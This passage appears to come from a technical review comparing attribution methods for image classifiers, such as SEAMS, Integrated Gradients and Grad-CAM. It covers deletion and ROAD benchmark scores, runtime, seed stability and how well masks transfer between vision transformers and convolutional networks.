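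| | Deletion, least important first (higher is better) | ROAD, top 10% kept (higher is better) | ROAD, least important first (higher is better) | ROAD, most important first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 68.1 ± 14.3 | 74.2 ± 24.4 | 80.2 ± 13.3 | 39.7 ± 24.8 |
| iGOS++ | 59.3 ± 14.2 | 42.8 ± 36.1 | 76.2 ± 14.5 | 27.4 ± 22.8 |
| Extremal perturbations | 55.7 ± 15.1 | 23.7 ± 32.4 | 70.4 ± 16.0 | 44.4 ± 25.6 |
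| DAVE | 61.9 ± 19.8 | 56.4 ± 34.3 | 76.7 ± 15.4 | 64.7 ± 24.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 54.0 ± 22.1 | 51.0 ± 35.3 | 83.1 ± 9.7 | 51.2 ± 29.0 |
| LeGrad | 56.4 ± 14.6 | 26.0 ± 34.0 | 71.3 ± 16.2 | 23.2 ± 19.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 40.2 ± 13.3 | 14.3 ± 26.0 | 65.8 ± 16.7 | 52.7 ± 26.7 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and LeGrad builds a map of patches from gradients with respect to the transformer's attention. SEAMS is clearly the best method in the first two columns. With 10% of the pixels kept, it beats DAVE by an average of 17.8 points, with a 95% interval from 15.2 to 20.7. SEAMS is also best on the same two tests with a second transformer, DeiT-III-B/16, where it scores 71.6 and 76.3.

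SEAMS was likely to win these tests because they are the closest to its loss. The first column is still good evidence, because a plain colour differs from the blur that SEAMS trained with. The ROAD column is harder to interpret, as a control by Trędowicz and colleagues on ViT-S/16 shows. Over 100 photographs, keeping 10% of the pixels, scattered at random, preserved a class probability of 51.6%, against 58.8% for SEAMS and 28.3% for Integrated Gradients. A box in the centre preserved 13.5%. Scattered pixels do well because interpolation restores much of the picture between them. A low score such as SmoothGrad's can therefore occur because the pixels are close together or because they are badly chosen, and the ViT-B/16 comparison has no random control to show which.

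The ranking changes when the test removes the most important pixels first. LeGrad and C-LRP, another attention-based method, tie for first, and SEAMS comes fourth. A mask that selects only enough evidence for the classification leaves out the rest, so removing the selected pixels may not hurt the classifier. The shape of their maps may also help LeGrad and C-LRP. Both work at the level of patches, so removing the pixels they rank highest leaves compact holes that interpolation cannot repair. Song and colleagues also found that blurring a map improves its score on this kind of test.

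SEAMS has a smaller lead on a different network and kind of image, a convolutional network that classifies retinal photographs of premature babies. It scored 65.9 on the first test and SmoothGrad scored 62.8, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### 50 steps or 500

SEAMS took 49.4 seconds per image in these tests on an RTX 3080 graphics card. It optimised three masks, each over 500 steps with four distorted copies per step, and used their median as the final map. This required 6,000 forward and backward passes through the model. DAVE took 1.1 seconds, Integrated Gradients 1.2, iGOS++ about 22 and extremal perturbations 40.

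Most of SEAMS's time is unnecessary for a good score. The next table covers the first 100 images.

| Steps | Seconds per image | Deletion, least important first | ROAD, top 10% kept | ROAD, top 20% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9 | 64.9 | 79.6 | 83.4 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 66.5 | 79.7 | 83.9 |
| 200 | 20.0 | 68.5 | 79.6 | 82.7 |
| 500 | 49.4 | 68.3 | 73.1 | 80.1 |

With ten times the steps, the probability at 10% falls by 6.5 points. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that a longer optimisation produces a sparser mask, which ranks fewer pixels. At 10%, the test keeps 5,018 pixels of a 224 × 224 photograph whatever the size of the mask, but in runs of 2,000 steps on ViT-B/16 the budget fell to about 1.5%, or 753 pixels. The other 4,265 pixels would have mask values close to zero, and the loss has done little to order them usefully. A shorter run leaves more pixels with intermediate values and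 so ranks more of the photograph. It may also leave a more scattered selection, which scores better with ROAD's interpolation.

A drop at a fixed 10% is therefore not evidence that the longer run found a worse explanation. Testing each mask at its own size would show whether the extra steps removed only unnecessary pixels.

Masks can also be found without gradient descent. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) rates greedy search as the most faithful approach. At each step, greedy search tests every remaining region and adds the one that raises the score most. A complete ranking of the 196 patches of ViT-B/16 takes $196 + 195 + \dots + 1 = 19{,}306$ model runs. The paper's own method, TRACE, searches for a single mask of fixed size, which can also serve as a starting point for the full search.

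### Preserving a class, a summary or every patch

Because $g$ can be any output, SEAMS can use the same optimiser to compare the effects of preserving the class probability, the model's summary embedding (the vector from which it predicts the class) and the vectors for all the patches. Suhail and colleagues' seven-term loss does not allow this comparison. The first three columns below are areas under the usual insertion and deletion curves on ViT-S/16, with standard deviations between 0.13 and 0.18. The budgets come from ten photographs.

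| Preserved output | Insertion | Deletion | Gap | Final budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probability | 0.822 | 0.257 | 0.565 | 1.7% |
| Summary embedding | 0.814 | 0.267 | 0.547 | 8.6% |
| Patch vectors | 0.789 | 0.284 | 0.505 | 6.3% |

Masks that preserve the embedding instead of the class probability keep the model's answer nearly as well. Their gap is only 0.018 smaller, even though the tests measure only the class probability, but they need about five times the budget. The extra pixels can belong to other objects. In a photograph of a sundae, the model assigns "ice cream" a probability of 0.47 and "chocolate sauce" 0.44. The embedding mask covers both, while the two class masks cover the scoop and the sauce separately, each with less than a sixth of the embedding mask's budget.

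In the ten photographs, a small mask preserved the embedding better than the patch vectors. With blur around the mask, the embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.918 with the original, where 1 is a perfect match. With grey instead of blur, the similarity fell to 0.740. The patch vectors reached only 0.689 even with blur. A mask limited to 6% of the image cannot preserve every patch's activations, even if the loss requires it.

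These results concern one target at a time, so they don't show what an internal target adds to a loss that already preserves the output. Zhang and McMillan come closer with their gradient filter, which limits how far an optimised mask can change the activations. On ResNet50 the filter improved the deletion score, which the mask was not optimised for. The unfiltered mask had a deletion area of 0.207, where lower is better, and the strict filter reduced it to 0.121. A looser filter, which only stops units that were inactive on the full photograph from becoming more active, reduced it to 0.093 and kept an insertion area of 0.626, still above Grad-CAM's 0.563.

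### Different seeds and different networks

Running SEAMS five times with different random seeds gives similar masks. For the class probability on ViT-S/16, the overlap of two masks divided by their union averages 0.617, and the correlation between masks is 0.84. Two masks of equal size with that overlap ratio share about 76% of their pixels.

However, every run starts with all the $\ell_i$ at zero, and the seed changes only the random distortions during optimisation. The agreement shows that this randomness has a modest effect, but not that the photograph has only one sufficient explanation or that SEAMS would find the same explanation from another starting point.

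The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients have no such randomness, but their maps can change when the photograph changes slightly. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana et al., 2026) measured this instability for 13 methods on eight networks with 1,000 photographs. On ResNet-50, the plain gradient had an instability score of 0.77 and SmoothGrad 0.24. On ViT-B/16, the scores were 2.69 and 0.70. The study didn't test optimised masks.

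SEAMS masks for different architectures have much less in common. Between ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, the overlap score is 0.127 and the correlation is 0.27. Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that the two networks rely on different evidence. The difference is certainly larger than the variation between seeds. However, in a separate check, masks for a trained model and the same model with random weights had a correlation of 0.278, so the masks for the two trained networks are no more correlated than those for a trained and an untrained one. The overlap score is higher for the two trained networks, at 0.127 compared with 0.042.

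Applying one network's mask to another network shows whether these differences affect the label. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022) calls this cross-testing. The figures below are class probabilities over 100 photographs, with 10% of the pixels kept and the rest filled in using ROAD's method.

| Source of the mask | On ViT-S/16 | On ConvNeXt-Tiny |
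|---|---|---|
| SEAMS on ViT-S/16 | 58.8% | 53.6% |
| SEAMS on ConvNeXt-Tiny | 60.3% | 67.7% |
| Random scattered pixels | 51.6% | 43.9% |

ConvNeXt-Tiny loses 14 points with the transformer's mask, but the transformer does slightly better with ConvNeXt-Tiny's mask than with its own. Masks that barely overlap can therefore work about equally well, as we would expect if a photograph contains several sufficient sets. Because the masks transfer, it is also unlikely that SEAMS merely finds patterns that fool one network. However, on the network not used in the optimisation, its masks beat random pixels by only about nine points, and the standard deviations are above 35 points.

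### Where gradient maps do better

Optimising a mask doesn't guarantee a better explanation. Zhang and McMillan, who had no stake in SEAMS, compared extremal perturbations with several maps on 3,000 photographs per network. On ResNet50, Grad-CAM scored better than extremal perturbations on both insertion (0.563 against 0.516, where higher is better) and deletion (0.139 against 0.149, where lower is better). On VGG16, extremal perturbations scored better on insertion but worse on deletion. Extremal perturbations took 33.5 seconds per image.

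Gradient-based methods win most clearly on the deletion test, which removes the most important pixels first. Integrated Gradients had the best deletion area on ResNet50, at 0.065, but the worst insertion area, at 0.154. Its top pixels are scattered across the image, and replacing them with a single colour may break up the image as much as it removes evidence. AttnLRP, which passes relevance scores backwards through a transformer, is a stronger example. On DeiT-Small, its deletion area was 0.061, compared with 0.165 for Zhang and McMillan's filtered mask and 0.243 for extremal perturbations. Its insertion area was 0.518, close to the 0.545 of extremal perturbations.

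A gradient map is also the better choice for ranking all the pixels. When the least important pixels were removed first, Integrated Gradients scored 83.1 over the whole ROAD curve on ViT-B/16, compared with 80.2 for SEAMS, and the two tied on DeiT-III-B/16. Integrated Gradients gives negative values to pixels that count against the class, so these are removed first and the class probability rises above its value on the full photograph. A SEAMS mask has no negative values, and most of its pixels are close to zero.

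Gradient maps are also useful for finding where small changes would alter the label. Trędowicz and colleagues let an attacker change only the 5% of pixels that each method ranked highest, by at most 8/255. On ViT-B/16, the attack succeeded on 98.8% of photographs when it used the pixels from Integrated Gradients and on 85.2% when it used those from SEAMS. They present the lower figure as evidence that SEAMS's pixels are more stable, but it is equally evidence that Integrated Gradients is better at finding the pixels to which the model is sensitive.

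In photographs with several copies of an object, such as a basket of strawberries, SEAMS usually marks one or a few, while DAVE marks them all. One strawberry may be enough for the classifier to assign the label, but a person looking for everything that affects the output needs a map like DAVE's.

Running time determines which method to use for a first look at a large collection. Nishankar and colleagues measured 26.5 milliseconds per image for Grad-CAM, so ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs would take 22 minutes. SEAMS would need about 29 days at 49.4 seconds per image, or just under three days with 50 steps.

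The best map for this purpose depends on the network. On ResNet-50, the peak of Grad-CAM's map fell inside the box around the object in 98% of photographs. On EfficientViT-B2, a transformer whose form of attention needs less computation, the figure was 55%, below the 61% for a random point. The methods' rankings on this test had an average correlation of only 0.35 across the eight networks.

A coarse map can also miss the fault an auditor is looking for. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes a network trained on more than 10,000 images to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The iGOS++ masks sometimes covered printed characters unrelated to the patient's lungs, while Grad-CAM pointed only to the chest.
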